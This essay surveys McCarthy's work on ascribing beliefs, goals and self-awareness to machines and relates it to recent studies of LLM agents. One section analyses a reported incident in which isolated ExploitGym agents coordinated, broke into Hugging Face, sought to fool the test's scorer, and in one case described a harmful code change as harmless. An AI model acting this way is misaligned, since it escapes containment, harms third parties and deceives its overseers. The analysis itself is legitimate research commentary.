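*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tests the agent's ability first, then changes its surroundings. The agent coped with intermediate goals and with changes that left the task equally difficult, but harder tasks and irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. An observer who saw it only in the original setting might have ascribed the right goal to it but mispredicted its response to such a cue.

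In both of these studies researchers set the goal. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether models have preferences that nobody gave them. They collected a model's choices across many scenarios and tested whether these fit a utility function u, a single scale on which the model prefers whatever is higher. A model that preferred tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea would fail. There is a stricter requirement for gambles, which is that the value of a gamble equals the average value of its results, weighted by their chances:

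`u(x with chance p, otherwise y) = p · u(x) + (1 − p) · u(y)`

Mazeika and colleagues report that more capable models made choices that were more coherent in this sense, and they conclude that value systems emerge in the models.

The main objection is that such preferences may be unstable. Even a model with no preference will answer a question that forces a choice. If it chooses differently when the options change places, or says "neither" when that is allowed, then the scale reflects how the questions were asked as much as it reflects the model. Coherent choices wouldn't prove that the model has goals either, because it could have merely learned which answers people approve of, and give them consistently without ever acting on them. The utility function would be better evidence of goals if it also predicted what the model does in tasks where nobody asks about its preferences.

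### Why the agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task required an agent to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. According to the test's makers, roughly 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited that way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

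OpenAI first reported that the agents had done this to steal solutions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, then called for research into the "motives" behind such incidents. The quotation marks recall the instructions for McCarthy's electric blanket. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) drop them in the report that followed, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the test, and not by stealing answer keys. They had spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

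Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version made no such check. The belief was still reasonable, because the test's public software does include one, as a reader pointed out in the online discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. McCarthy used false beliefs to diagnose faults, and here the agents' false belief and their goal of passing together explain days of work that would otherwise make no sense.

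An "answer key" could mean the flags or worked solutions that use the specified weakness. The table sets out what each motive predicts.

| Circumstance | If they wanted answers | If they wanted to understand the scorer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can already produce the flags | They have no reason to look for flags | They keep investigating | They kept investigating, and later broke into Hugging Face |
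| They think their task has no valid solution | They have no reason to look for one | They need a way round the scorer | Many were very confident of this |
| They gain access to records of other agents' runs | They look for solutions | They look for signs of how scoring works | They hoped to learn about scoring, but the same records could contain solutions |
| They write down reasons for joining | Solutions come up most | The scorer comes up most | The scorer came up most |
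| They find nothing useful about the scorer | They continue | They lose interest | Activity fell, but many runs had also ended suddenly |

The strongest evidence is in the first row. It resembles the test that Ward and colleagues propose, except that the agents achieved the outcome that an experimenter would have guaranteed. They kept going after they had the flags, so getting the flags can't have been the reason for what they did next. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, made the same point in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), comparing the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them.

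An agent that thought its task impossible had no use for a worked solution, but other agents may have had solvable tasks and wanted one. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) lists finding solutions among the less common reasons that agents gave, along with obtaining credentials and infrastructure that they could share. How often agents gave a reason is evidence of motive only as far as their written reasoning reflects why they acted.

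Many agents may have joined the attack mainly because others asked them to. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the message board took part. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as outside their task, but expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. If most agents joined mainly because they were asked, they would have joined whatever project the group was working on, and perhaps only the few that handed out the work were interested in the scorer.

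If the agents wanted to pass, they intended to understand the scorer only as a means to passing, just as GPT-4 intended its user to say "monkey" only as a means. But a wish to pass doesn't explain everything they did, since some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some of these had little of their budget left and so less to lose, and some believed that they could no longer pass. Another agent proposed an experiment of this kind but gave up its own attempt at it because the risk to its task was too great. An observer who ascribed the same goal to all the agents would have mispredicted either this one or those that went ahead.

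A better test would give new agents a full description of a scorer that does check their methods. If the original agents wanted to understand the scorer, the new ones should ignore Hugging Face and go straight to deceiving the scorer, but if the original agents wanted worked solutions, the new ones should still try to get in. OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved, which it calls its "highly-persistent internal model", so Wijk and colleagues could not run experiments on it. Their investigation did not cover how the agents' motives arose in training.

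They also had far too much material to read themselves and left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent or so. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, so its summaries may have made the agents' reasons sound better than they were.

### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, had already warned against inferring motives from this kind of evidence. They compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers ascribed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They think research on scheming should avoid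 the same mistakes.

In a famous anecdote, Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from American Sign Language, saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed about the water and then about the bird, and no amount of detail about that one occasion can show which.

The Hugging Face investigation is less prone to this problem than a collection of striking quotations would be, because the investigators counted the agents that joined and the reasons they gave. But many of the report's quotations still show agents exclaiming over their discoveries. When a reader asked in the online discussion how typical these were, the reply was that excitement seemed common, but that the investigators had been more likely to look at moments when agents made large advances and had not studied emotional language systematically. The investigation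 also had no comparison group, such as agents that knew how the scorer worked. The report doesn't define "motivated" either, so readers need a definition like that of Ward and colleagues to see what would count against the claim.

One reply to Summerfield and colleagues, based on McCarthy's standard of usefulness, is that correct predictions can justify a mental word however little the system resembles a person. If Washoe had invented "water bird" as a name for swans, she should also have used it for a swan on dry land, whereas if she was only signing about what she saw, she should have signed "bird". Both the ape researchers and their critics could accept this test. The reply doesn't justify ascribing a motive after the event without ever deriving a prediction from it.

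The same standard can show when a description claims too much. If the agents had been scheming against their developers, they should have tried to hide their plans from people. At least 20 percent of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the reasoning they wrote down was always about fooling the automatic scorer. The agents also seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, even though anyone at OpenAI could have read the plan there.

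The investigators did find a few attempts to mislead people. In one, an agent proposed a harmful change to Hugging Face's code and described it as harmless. An observer has good reason to say that this agent tried to deceive whoever would review the change, but not to say the same of all 700.

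## Sentences a robot holds about its own mind

An observer can say that a household robot intends to clean the hall even if the robot contains no sentence about itself. McCarthy's second question was which sentences about its own mind a robot should have. He answered it as a designer, by asking what each kind of sentence would enable the robot to do. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he remarked that the machines people had so far found useful rarely had beliefs about beliefs, but he thought programs would need them once they had to reason about what knowledge they lacked and where to get it.

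In McCarthy's terms, a machine introspects when it comes to have beliefs about its own mental state. Simple cases already existed in 1979. A program might check whether it had some piece of information and request it if it didn't. Many operating systems added up their own code every few minutes and compared the total with an earlier one, to check that no fault had changed the code. McCarthy thought that introspection should in principle be easier for programs than for people, because a program can inspect its entire memory. In his view, programs had done little interesting introspection so far only because programmers didn't yet know how to make a program look at itself usefully.

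### Four levels of self-awareness

McCarthy treats awareness as belief in certain sentences, so self-awareness is belief in sentences about oneself. He expected to find many kinds of self-awareness rather than a single property that a machine has or lacks, and he described four levels.

At the first level, a machine has a substantial set of fluents that it can almost always observe or control. Those it can observe, such as the brightness in front of it, correspond to the senses, and McCarthy called those it can control, such as the angle of an arm joint, motor parameters. He was inclined to count this as the most primitive form of self-consciousness, but had no strong arguments against requiring more. A thermostat probably falls short of this level, since it observes only one quantity and controls only one signal.

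The second level requires a term, "I", that stands for the machine. It must refer to a lasting object, and some predicates that apply to other objects must apply to this one too. For example, its location can change, and other things can't pass through it. A robot at this level can use the same rule about narrow doorways for itself and for a sofa. In a message to an AI mailing list, McCarthy (1987) made the similar point that programs can predict what might break them by applying physics to their own bodies. But he didn't want to require a single body, because that would exclude a computer whose senses and limbs were in several places.

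At the third level, "I" is one actor among others, and the conditions that allow it to do something are similar to those that allow others to do similar things. If the robot sees that another robot can't open the garage without a key, it can conclude that it will need a key too.

At the fourth level, predicates such as "believes", "wants" and "can" apply to "I". The machine also needs beliefs about past situations and must be able to imagine future ones.

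The advice taker shows why the third and fourth levels need more than the right vocabulary. Its sentences included the term "I", which had a location, and it stored a want:

`want(at(I, airport))`

But `want` in this sentence has no argument for who is doing the wanting. `want(at(Pat, airport))` would have meant that the program wanted Pat to be at the airport, and the program could not have recorded that Pat wanted to be there. It had a goal, but no concept of wanting that it could apply to both itself and people.

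### A memory that the robot can observe

In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) asked how much consciousness of its own mind a robot would need to do the tasks people will give it, and answered, "It's quite a lot." *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (McCarthy, 1995), his review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose, describes the basic design. All of the robot's knowledge consists of logical sentences in its memory, and part of that memory is its consciousness. A sentence has to enter this part before the robot can reason with it. The robot's conclusions also enter consciousness, crowding some older sentences out into the main memory.

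Some sentences about the surroundings enter the robot's consciousness automatically, for instance when someone comes into the room. The robot can get others by turning its camera or by performing a mental action, such as retrieving a sentence from its main memory. Self-awareness works the same way. The robot observes its consciousness or its memory as a whole, and the resulting sentences also enter its consciousness.

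McCarthy (1995) revised the paper until 2002, and the later version defines conscious information as information the robot can observe. Observing it produces further conscious knowledge, which he calls introspective knowledge. The robot could go on observing each new piece of knowledge indefinitely, but each observation is another action, and the robot can stop when there is nothing more to gain.

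The two descriptions of consciousness fit together only if the robot reasons with the same sentences that it observes. The faulty scheduler reported one belief about Jones's quota but acted on a different table. McCarthy's design makes this fault less likely, because a sentence has to pass through consciousness before it can affect the robot's reasoning. The fault could still occur if a sentence such as "I believe that the hall is clean" stayed in memory after the robot had dropped the belief, and the robot didn't observe itself again.

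### What the robot should observe

The simplest observations on McCarthy's list concern the robot's body: the positions of its arms, its relation to nearby objects, and important internal quantities such as the state of its power supply. The robot can also observe whether it knows something, such as a person's telephone number. The other observations concern its past, goals and reasons, and each allows the robot to do something it otherwise couldn't.

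A robot that keeps a journal of physical and intellectual events can refer to its past beliefs, observations and actions. Suppose the vacuuming robot left the hall half clean yesterday because it believed that the guests had cancelled, and has since learned that they hadn't. If it only corrects its belief, it can no longer explain why it stopped. If its journal also records the old belief, it can answer that it stopped because it wrongly believed the guests had cancelled.

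The robot should also observe its goal structure and form sentences about it. Many programs already kept a stack of subgoals and worked on the most recent one first. McCarthy (1997), in *Todd Moody's Zombies*, points out that this isn't enough unless the stack is "observable and not merely obeyable". The robot might be clearing a jammed brush to clean the hall, and cleaning the hall because guests are coming. If the guests cancel, a program that can only obey its stack will keep clearing the brush, while one that can read the stack as sentences can work out that the reason for both tasks is gone. Cohen and Levesque's agents need this ability, since they may drop a goal when they no longer believe in the reason for it.

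By observing its intentions, the robot can ignore possibilities they make irrelevant. If it intends to spend the afternoon in the hall, it doesn't need to work out how to get the vacuum cleaner into the garden. An intention can also give it new things to think about. In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, McCarthy (2004) writes that if he intends to drive through Pensacola, Florida, he will think about visiting Pat Hayes, his 1969 co-author.

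The robot needs to know how it arrived at its beliefs because most of the important ones will be uncertain. It will have reached them by nonmonotonic reasoning, which draws conclusions that new information may overturn. For example, it may assume a door is unlocked because nothing suggests otherwise. McCarthy wanted the robot to record each belief's pedigree, meaning the beliefs it was derived from, so that it could revise the belief if any of those changed. Programs called reason maintenance systems already kept such records, but not as sentences they could use in reasoning.

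A robot can use a belief's pedigree to answer the question "Why do I believe p?" McCarthy also wanted it to answer "Why don't I believe p?", which is harder because a belief the robot never formed has no pedigree. Suppose the robot's owner asks why it doesn't believe that the dog is deaf. The robot has to think of what would have led it to that belief, such as being told so or seeing the dog fail to come when called, and then find that its journal contains no such event.

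McCarthy also wanted the robot to treat its entire mental state up to the present as an object. He called such an object a context, and used the formula `ist(c, p)` to say that the sentence p is true in context c. The robot could then reason about all its beliefs at once. For example, it might find that the kitchen thermometer has been faulty since noon and decide to doubt everything it has concluded from the readings since then, without first listing those conclusions.

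Finally, the robot should know which goals it can achieve and which actions it can choose between. McCarthy found this introspective side of free will almost entirely missing from chess programs.

In the 1997 article, McCarthy concluded that these abilities together amount to a substantial fraction of human consciousness. He presented them as design requirements and never claimed to have built a robot that met them. In the abstract of the 1995 paper, he acknowledged that programs with this kind of consciousness didn't yet exist, though some had parts of it.

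### Penrose and stepping outside a theory

The ability to treat one's own mental state as an object was also part of McCarthy's answer to Penrose. Kurt Gödel had proved that for any consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, there are true sentences the theory can't prove. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can recognize that such a sentence is true, so their understanding can't consist of running a computer program.

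McCarthy replied that a program can construct the unprovable sentence too. It can apply Gödel's method to the theory it has been using and add the new sentence to get a stronger theory. Penrose's side can answer that the stronger theory has its own unprovable sentence, and that a human can work out from the program how far this process could take it. The argument then becomes very technical, and McCarthy doubted that the possibilities of human thought, outside one branch of mathematical logic, could depend on such details.

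McCarthy's more general complaint was that Penrose reasoned about theories as objects but never considered a program that did the same. This is a fair criticism of Penrose's comparison between people and programs, but it doesn't show that a program could recognize every mathematical truth that a person can, and McCarthy didn't say it did. When people accept Gödel's sentence, they rely on the belief that the original theory is sound. A program that treats its earlier beliefs as a context could also believe that they are sound, and like people, it could be wrong.

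### Mental situations and mental actions

A robot that observes its own mind needs a way to describe how that mind changes. In *Mental situation calculus* (1985), McCarthy proposed using the formalism he already had for the physical world. A mental situation contains the subject's beliefs, desires and intentions. A mental event produces a new mental situation, just as walking to the car produces a new physical one. Mental actions are an important class of mental events.

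In the 2004 notes, the agent is aware of certain mental fluents and their values. Hunger is a simple example. A program could state that someone is hungry in situation s by writing `Hungry(s)`, but McCarthy preferred to write

`Holds(Hungry, s)`

In the first version, "Hungry" is a predicate, and first-order logic doesn't allow sentences about predicates. In the second, it names an object, so the agent can compare it with other objects such as Thirsty or Bored. A robot could likewise compare its need for power with its need for repair and decide which to deal with first.

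McCarthy did not sharply separate self-awareness from other awareness. He thought being aware that you are hot is much like being aware that the room is hot, and he saw no need, at that time, for a special mechanism for self-observation. He also advised against simplifying too early. For example, he thought researchers should not treat intentions as a kind of goal until they knew whether the difference mattered.

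His best example of a mental action comes from colouring a map of the United States with four colours so that no two neighbouring states have the same one. California has only three neighbours. However the other states are coloured, there will be a colour left for it, so a program can postpone it to the end. With California postponed, Arizona also has only three neighbours left, so the program can postpone it too. The program can postpone every state this way and then colour them all without undoing a choice. To do this, it has to look at its list of goals and change their order before working on any of them.

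McCarthy (1985) hoped to describe the control of reasoning in general by such means. A program would mostly move from one mental situation to a better one, or carry out plans it had committed to. This would have fulfilled his 1959 promise that the advice taker would represent even its methods of choosing what to deduce as sentences. But in the draft *Mental situations* (McCarthy, 1988), he wrote that he didn't know of any progress in expressing such methods as sentences. In the 2004 notes, he was still calling for axioms that describe what mental actions do.

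McCarthy thought self-awareness would be most useful for programs that run continuously, since a program that only computes an answer has little need of it. In one of his examples, a reasoning program uses a theorem prover written by someone else. The program could check the prover's intermediate results from time to time, find that too many are redundant, and restart it with a rule against generating sentences of that form. He also wanted SNARK, a theorem prover by Mark Stickel, to be able to detect that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas. Two years later, McCarthy complained that the language used by Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, couldn't express that it considered many more irrelevant moves than a human does. Its designers had seen no need for this, and it wasn't needed to win at chess, but without it the program couldn't reason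 about how to correct the weakness.

### The low battery

Most of the formulas in the 2004 notes are about a person called Pat. One says that Pat intends to eat dinner at home:

`Ist(Awareness(Pat), Intend(I, Mod(At(Home), Eat(Dinner))))`

Pat's awareness is the context here, so "I" means Pat. The term beginning with "Mod" is the result of applying "at home" to the act of eating dinner. Another formula means roughly that Pat will eventually do what he intends, unless something is abnormal.

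A third shows how awareness can lead to action. Pat is driving to work, which he could do from habit with little awareness of it. Then he becomes aware that he needs cigarettes and that he is about to pass a shop that sells them:

`Aware(Pat, Driving(Job, s), s) ∧ Aware(Pat, Needs(Cigarettes), s) ∧ Aware(Pat, About-to-pass(CigaretteStore, s), s) → Occurs(StopAt(CigaretteStore), s)`

All three things must be true and also in Pat's mind, because otherwise he would drive past. Under the formula as written, however, he has to stop even if he is late for a meeting. Bar-Hillel had made a similar complaint about the advice taker. McCarthy called the formula a simple sentence and said that its use of "aware" might need repair.

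The most useful formulas are a pair about a machine that has a battery. In the first, the machine knows that it will always be aware of a low battery:

`Knows(Machine, ∀s′ (LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)`

In the second, perhaps because a sensor is broken, it knows that it won't necessarily be aware of it:

`Knows(Machine, ¬∀s′ (LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)`

Suppose that two robots have no sentence about a low battery in their consciousness. If one knows the first formula and observes that it isn't aware of a low battery, it can conclude that the battery isn't low and carry on cleaning. If the other knows the second formula, it can't draw this conclusion and should measure the voltage or return to its charger after a fixed time. The robots may have the same beliefs about their batteries and the hall, but they should act differently because they have different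 beliefs about their own awareness.

The second formula means that the robot knows there is some situation in which its battery is low and it isn't aware of it. This is stronger than not knowing the first formula, since a new robot with no information about how reliable its sensor is may know neither the first formula nor that such a situation exists. The situation need not be one that actually occurs, because situations in McCarthy's calculus can be merely possible.

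The robot could learn the second formula from its journal. If the journal shows that the robot once stopped in the hall with an empty battery, and that it had no sentence about a low battery beforehand, that single case is enough. The first formula is much harder to learn, because it covers every situation and no number of timely warnings can prove it. The robot would have to get it from its designer, or accept it as a nonmonotonic conclusion and record its pedigree in case the sensor fails.

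McCarthy didn't see much use for sentences such as "I am aware that I am aware". He expected more from conditional sentences like the first battery formula, which state what the robot will be aware of if something happens. These are predictions about the robot's own mind, and it can rely on them only if its design doesn't let it make them false.

### A program that refuses its own prediction

A program with enough free memory can predict how it would react to a particular input by simulating itself. In the 1979 paper, McCarthy wrote that this "smells of paradox". Like a Life robot, a program that could predict its own action before taking it could do something else instead. For example, if someone told the vacuuming robot to go right at the end of the hall when it predicted left, and left when it predicted right, its prediction would be wrong either way.

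McCarthy concluded that self-simulation must be slow, and this case shows why. To predict its choice, the robot has to simulate every step that leads to it, and under the new rule one of those steps is making the prediction. The simulation therefore has to contain a simulation of itself, so it never finishes.

The argument shows only that no method of prediction can be both quick and correct for every program. A robot that ignores its predictions when it acts can predict itself easily. It may know that it always goes left at the end of the hall, or that it will return to its charger when the battery is low. The difficulty arises when the prediction helps determine the choice. McCarthy's two-stage account of free will avoids this difficulty, because the robot can compare the results of its possible actions without knowing which one it will choose.

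### Montague's paradox

There is a second limit on what the robot can consistently say about its own knowledge. When McCarthy suggested a language for the objects of belief, he wanted to restrict it to avoid "the paradoxical self-references" that the logician Richard Montague had discussed in 1963. Montague showed that in theories that treat "knows" or "necessarily" as a predicate of sentences, seemingly harmless principles contradict each other.

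Two principles are enough. The first is that whatever the robot knows is true. The second is that if we can prove a sentence from the robot's basic principles, including these two, then the robot knows that sentence. Now let D be a sentence that is true exactly if the robot doesn't know D:

`D ↔ ¬Knows(Robot, "D")`

The contradiction follows in three steps:

1. Suppose the robot knows D. By the first principle, D is true, so the robot doesn't know D. The supposition contradicts itself, so the robot doesn't know D.
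2. But that is just what D states, so we have proved D.
3. By the second principle, the robot therefore knows D, which contradicts the first step.

Banning the words "this sentence" wouldn't help. Gödel showed that any theory that includes some arithmetic and can describe its own sentences contains sentences equivalent to D. A robot that reasons about its own memory may well have such a theory.

Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that replacing knowledge with belief, which can be false, isn't enough to avoid the problem. Suppose an idealized agent believes basic arithmetic, draws all the logical consequences of its beliefs, and believes that it has each belief it has. If it also believes every sentence of the form "If I believe p, then p is true", then it believes everything. McCarthy wanted a robot to keep a critical view of its beliefs, which gave him a practical reason to avoid the last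 assumption.

Montague concluded that logicians should treat "necessarily" as an operator that attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, rather than as a predicate that applies to the sentence's name. This blocks the usual way of constructing D. But with only an operator, the robot can't say that some conclusion it has drawn since noon is false, because it can't generalize over its beliefs without treating them as objects. McCarthy's list requires such generalizations. He came to prefer abstract propositions to sentences as the objects of belief, but this doesn't automatically remove the problem, since a language expressive enough about propositions may allow self-reference again.

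Putting times into the sentences helps more. McCarthy's wording already suggests this, since the robot is to regard its mental state "up to the present" as an object. Consider a sentence E that says that E isn't in the robot's memory at noon. If E isn't there at noon, it is true, and a minute later the robot can check its journal and store E without contradiction. If E is there at noon, the robot has a false belief. The paradox arises only if the robot knows at once everything that anyone could prove from its principles, and no machine that reasons in steps does. Designers who use an idealized logic of knowledge still have to restrict its language or its principles.

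### What McCarthy would leave out

McCarthy thought human self-awareness was the best guide available to a designer, but he didn't want to copy all of it, and he wrote in 2004 that many aspects of it "are bugs". The 1987 message gives an example. Evolution connected our drives directly to the actions that satisfy them, so we are not fully rational, and we sometimes find that we prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A program's methods might also lead to circular preferences, and he wanted the program to be able to notice this and change them. But he saw no reason to build in the drives, and he expected programs to be able to compare possible futures more easily than people do.

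He would also have left out human emotional structure, since robots could succeed without it. He still thought a robot would benefit from something we could properly call hopes, because a particular hope can last for years while the state of the brain changes constantly, so the robot can observe it and plan around it. Human fear isn't simply the opposite of hope, because it affects the body. A robot's fear might be, but he advised against jumping to the conclusion that designers should build it that way. In his short story *The Robot and the Baby*, the law requires household robots to follow a "not-a-person principle", first proposed in 1995, the year of his paper on robot consciousness. One of these robots tells a neglectful mother that her baby will die without human love, and she orders it to love the baby itself.

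In other respects McCarthy wanted robots to go beyond people. A person can't observe the state of his own brain in any detail, but a designer can let a program read every part of its memory. People apparently can't say how the sensation of red differs from that of blue, but McCarthy noted that what a robot can usefully express in formulas need not match what people can say.

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. Some philosophers think that a full description of what a brain does would leave out qualia. McCarthy answered in the abstract of the 2002 version that if so, "it looks like robots won't need them" to behave in any way that humans do. This leaves open whether qualia exist. If they add nothing to the processes that produce behaviour, a designer needs to build only those processes.

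The philosopher Todd Moody had discussed zombies, imaginary beings that behave as we do but have no experience, and described them as puzzled by human talk of consciousness. McCarthy objected that if zombies behave like people, they will talk about consciousness with as much apparent understanding as Moody does. To do that, they will need what Moody might call pseudo-consciousness, with all the observable qualities of human consciousness, including what a person can report about it.

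To imitate a person perfectly, a robot would also have to say that it couldn't explain how red differs from blue. If it could read its own camera's signals, it could explain the difference, so its designer would have to prevent it from reading them or teach it to pretend. McCarthy didn't want to do either, and the robots he wanted to build would therefore have been easy to tell from people in a conversation about colour.

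Calling any of this "consciousness" is open to dispute. In *First, Scale Up to the Robotic Turing Test, Then Worry About Feeling*, Stevan Harnad argues that having data and being able to act on them is not enough for consciousness, because a machine can easily identify a cat without feeling anything. He thinks unconscious knowing makes no more sense than unfelt feeling. By this standard, McCarthy's robot would have none of the consciousness he ascribed to it, however many sentences it held about itself. But Harnad also says that robotics is about the capacity to perform, and McCarthy's list of self-observations concerns only that capacity. In his 1985 note *If consciousness didn't exist, we'd have to invent it*, McCarthy claimed only that robots living among people would need something so like consciousness that "we might as well call it consciousness". Someone who agrees with Harnad can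 call it something else and still use McCarthy's design.

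## Knowing that one does not know

McCarthy wanted a robot to observe, among other things about itself, whether it knows a certain person's telephone number. It can establish that it knows the number by finding it in memory or deducing it. A robot that doesn't know the number has nothing to find, yet McCarthy thought a robot would often have to conclude that it can't answer a question from memory and must look elsewhere.

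In his 1977 lecture, McCarthy gave the example of a robot that has to open a safe and hasn't worked out the combination. More thinking might help if the robot already has the facts it needs. For example, it may know the owner's birthday and know that she uses it backwards as a combination, but not have put the two together. If the robot can conclude that no amount of reasoning would produce the combination, it should stop thinking and ask someone. People draw such conclusions easily. If someone asks you whether the President is standing, sitting or lying down at this moment, you will normally say you don't know, and you will ignore a suggestion to think harder.

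A failed search for a proof doesn't show that no proof exists, because the proof may be one step beyond the point where the program stopped. Running the program for longer doesn't solve the problem. In first-order logic, a systematic search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can recognize every case in which there is none.

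### Pat knows Mike's telephone number

Before a robot can reason about ignorance, it needs a way to write down what someone knows. The obvious formula for "Pat knows Mike's telephone number" is

`knows(pat, telephone(mike))`

Suppose that Mary lives with Mike and has the same number:

`telephone(mary) = telephone(mike)`

First-order logic lets us replace a term with an equal one, so if Pat knows Mike's telephone number and Mary has the same number, it follows that Pat knows Mary's number. But Pat may never have heard of Mary. The same replacement is valid for dialling, since anyone who dials Mike's number also dials Mary's, whether he realizes it or not.

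Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, noticed this difference in the nineteenth century. The most popular remedy in McCarthy's time was modal logic, which treats "Pat knows" as an operator and forbids such replacements after it. McCarthy objected that AI would need more operators for belief, wanting, necessity and much else, all in one system, and that defining what the system's formulas mean would be extremely complex.

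McCarthy (1979), in *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, kept ordinary logic and added concepts to the objects it describes. Small letters stand for things and capitals for concepts of them, so `mike` is the man and `Mike` is the concept of him. The function `telephone` takes a person to a number, while `Telephone` takes the concept of a person to the concept of that person's number. Pat's knowledge is now a relation between Pat and a concept:

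`know(pat, Telephone(Mike))`

A function called `denot` leads from a concept to the thing it is a concept of, and connects the two vocabularies:

`denot(Telephone(P)) = telephone(denot(P))`

Mike's and Mary's numbers are equal, but `Telephone(Mike)` and `Telephone(Mary)` are two different concepts, so we can't replace one with the other. To conclude that Pat knows Mary's number, we would also need to know that he knows the two numbers are the same. *McCarthy's Telephone Number Problem*, a slide from the University at Buffalo, shows another solution, which uses a single vocabulary. It allows replacement only in relations marked as "transparent", which include dialling but not knowing.

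Concepts also make it possible to state what one person knows about another's knowledge. The formula `know(pat, Telephone(Mike))` is either true or false, and if those two values were all that Joe could know, he would know either every true statement or none. McCarthy therefore added a function `Know`, with a capital, whose value is a proposition. There can be any number of different true propositions, and Joe may know some and not others:

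`true(Know(Joe, Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike))))`

This means that Joe knows whether Pat knows Mike's number. McCarthy treats knowing a proposition like knowing a telephone number. In both cases one knows a value, and the value of a proposition is true or false. Knowing that a proposition is true then means that it is true and that one knows whether it is true.

He also connected knowing what something is with knowing that something is so. Write K for "knows that" and Concept1(a) for the standard concept of a, which for a telephone number could be its digits. Then

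`true(Know(P, X)) ↔ ∃a true(K(P, Equal(X, Concept1(a))))`

Someone knows Mike's number if there is a number a, given by its standard concept, such that he knows that Mike's number is a. This definition excludes a person who knows only that Mike's number is the one written on the kitchen wall. It works well for numbers, but McCarthy found it hard to say what it would mean to know Mike himself.

McCarthy called the paper preliminary and did not give a full set of axioms. Lewis Creary showed him that the notation couldn't express every reading of "Pat knows that Mike knows what Joan last asserted", and McCarthy thought concepts of concepts would probably be necessary. The simpler formulas are enough for a robot that has to make a telephone call. If it can establish `¬know(robot, Telephone(Mike))` and has `know(pat, Telephone(Mike))` in memory, it can plan to ask Pat.

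### Where is the dog?

The first of these is the difficult one to establish. McCarthy began from the intuition that you can't work out what the President is doing because any answer is consistent with everything else you know.

Logic makes this precise. Suppose we assign true or false to each of a few simple sentences. Logicians call the assignment a model of the premises if it makes all of them true (this sense of "model" is unrelated to language models). A sentence follows from the premises if it is true in every model of them. We can therefore show that a sentence doesn't follow by finding one model in which it is false, and that its denial doesn't follow by finding one in which it is true.

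Suppose the household robot wants to know whether the dog is outside, and has four premises:

1. The garden door is open.
2. If the dog is outside, the garden door is open.
3. The dog is outside or in the kitchen.
4. The dog is not both outside and in the kitchen.

The premises contain three simple sentences, which can be true or false in eight combinations. Two of these are models of the premises:

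| Sentence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The garden door is open | true | true |
| The dog is outside | true | false |
| The dog is in the kitchen | false | true |

The dog is outside in one model and not in the other, so no amount of reasoning from these premises can settle the question for the robot. The table also shows where the robot should look. Checking the door again is pointless because it is open in both models. The models differ on whether the dog is in the kitchen, so if the robot looks there and finds no dog, only model A remains and the dog must be outside.

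The table can also show that someone else is ignorant. Suppose that everything Mike knows follows from two propositions, P₀ and Q₀. In 1977 McCarthy expressed this by circumscription, a form of reasoning that jumps to the conclusion that the things we can show to have a property are the only ones that have it:

`Φ(P₀) ∧ Φ(Q₀) ∧ ∀P ∀Q (Φ(P) ∧ Φ(P implies Q) → Φ(Q)) → ∀P (knows(Mike, P) → Φ(P))`

Here Φ can be any property of propositions. If both starting propositions have Φ, and modus ponens never leads from propositions that have it to one that doesn't, then everything Mike knows has Φ. Let Mike's two starting propositions be the robot's first two premises, and let Φ be truth in model B. Both premises have Φ, and modus ponens preserves it. "The dog is outside" doesn't have Φ, so Mike doesn't know that the dog is outside. The same argument with model A shows that he doesn't know that the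 dog is not outside.

### If the theory is consistent

A household robot has far more than four beliefs, so it can't draw up a table for all of them. By 1995, McCarthy had found a way around this problem in Gödel's work. In 1940 Gödel published a proof about the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. He assumed, without proving it, that set theory is consistent, and showed that it remains so when the hypothesis is added as an axiom. Set theory therefore can't refute the hypothesis. In 1963 Paul Cohen proved the same for the denial of the hypothesis, so set theory can't prove it either.

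Write Con(T) for "no contradiction follows from T". To show that a theory T leaves p open, the robot has to establish two statements:

`Con(T) → Con(T + p)`

`Con(T) → Con(T + ¬p)`

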